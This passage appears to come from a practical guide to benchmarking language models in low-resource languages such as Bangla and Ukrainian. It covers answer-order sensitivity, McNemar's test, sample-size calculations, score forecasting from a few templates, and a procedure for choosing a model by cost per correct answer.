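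Changing the order of the answer options can also change which model wins. With the options in one fixed order and the relevant law found by a search program, Qwen3.5 4B scored 55.8% in Bangla and Gemma 4 E2B scored 54.8%. Mahadi and colleagues then moved the correct answer through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. Qwen's score fell to 28.6% and Gemma's to 37.7%.

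### Comparing two models on the same questions

A fair comparison gives both models the same questions, prompt and reasoning setting, but the difference between their scores may still be due to chance. McNemar's test, which Ovcharov used on the court decisions, uses the questions that only one model gets right to estimate how likely that is. If model A alone answers b of the n questions correctly and model B alone answers c correctly, the difference in accuracy is (b − c) / n.

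If the models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on 700 questions, model A alone is right on 38 and model B alone is right on 18. Then χ² is 400/56, or 7.1, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When the models disagree on only a few questions, an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities is more accurate.

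The number of questions needed depends on the difference d that the buyer wants to detect and on the share ψ of questions where one model is right and the other wrong. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, the standard approximation is

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

To detect a 3-point difference between models that disagree in correctness on 8% of questions, set d to 0.03 and ψ to 0.08:

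n = (0.554 + 0.236)² / 0.0009 ≈ 695

That is about 700 questions. The number rises quickly as the models disagree more often or the difference gets smaller:

| Questions where only one model is right | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 700 | 250 | Impossible |
| 20% | 1,740 | 630 | 155 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 940 | 235 |

(A difference of 10 points is impossible in the first row because the models disagree on only 8% of questions.)

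Ovcharov's original Ukrainian study tested the two models on the same 273 decisions, and they disagreed on 8% of them. With those numbers, the study could reliably detect an accuracy difference of about five points. Testing the models on different questions would be much less efficient. Detecting a difference between true accuracies of 90% and 93% would then take about 1,350 questions per model.

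The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. A translation of a question, or a copy with different numbers, adds much less information than a new question. Mahadi and colleagues therefore treat their 398 question-language pairs as 199 independent questions. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that using 20 versions of each arithmetic problem instead of 10 reduced the margin of error by only 3%.

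A buyer who compares several pairs of models also needs a stricter significance threshold. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons.

### Forecasting a score from a few problems

Many organisations can't write 700 specialist questions in a low-resource language. If a model already has scores in other languages, a few questions may be enough for a rough estimate. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested how much their forecasts for a new language improved when they added results from a few arithmetic templates in that language:

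| Templates in the new language | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 8.38 |
| 2 | 7.02 |
| 5 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 2.73 |

Using ten templates cuts the forecast error by 30%, but using only one or two makes the forecast worse, because a single unusually easy or hard problem can skew it. A buyer who tries a model on two questions may therefore learn less than one who looks up its results in other languages.

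Ten templates also ranked the models in nearly the same order as all 100 did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The models' scores were so far apart that even an imprecise test could rank them. A score based on ten templates has a standard error of 7.3 points, so a test that short can rule out weak models but can't separate two good ones.

The forecast relies on matching questions in other languages, which exist for arithmetic and some medical exams. They are harder to produce for law, because the correct answer to a question about Bangladeshi procedure may be wrong in India.

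### A procedure for choosing a model

1. **Make a shortlist.** Include only models that fit the organisation's hardware and privacy rules. Choose from several families and, where possible, take two sizes from each. Published results in the target language are the best starting point, but check them for contamination and formatting failures.
2. **Count tokens on your own text.** Run each model's tokenizer on typical documents, such as 50 court decisions or discharge letters. This shows whether they fit in the context window and provides the input side of the cost formula.
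3. **Test on your own questions.** Use unpublished questions that a specialist wrote in the target language, and ask for answers in the form the work requires. Read some of the responses marked wrong to make sure the scoring program hasn't misread them. About 100 questions can eliminate weak candidates and show how often the others disagree, which determines how many more questions the final comparison needs.
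4. **Compare the cost per correct answer.** Divide the total cost of the test by the number of correct answers, but only for models that are accurate enough for the job.

The accuracy requirement in the last step matters because the cheapest correct answers can come from a poor model. On the English medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B cost Nananukul and Kejriwal 8 cents per 1,000 correct answers, but it got more than a third of the questions wrong. For the same number of correct answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 32 cents and was right 86.8% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna cost $3.29 and was right 87.9% of the time. Over the whole test, Luna cost $8.05 more than Flash and answered 32 more questions correctly, or about 25 cents for each additional correct answer. A clinic would probably pay that to avoid a mistake, if Luna's lead of about one point also held on the clinic's own questions.
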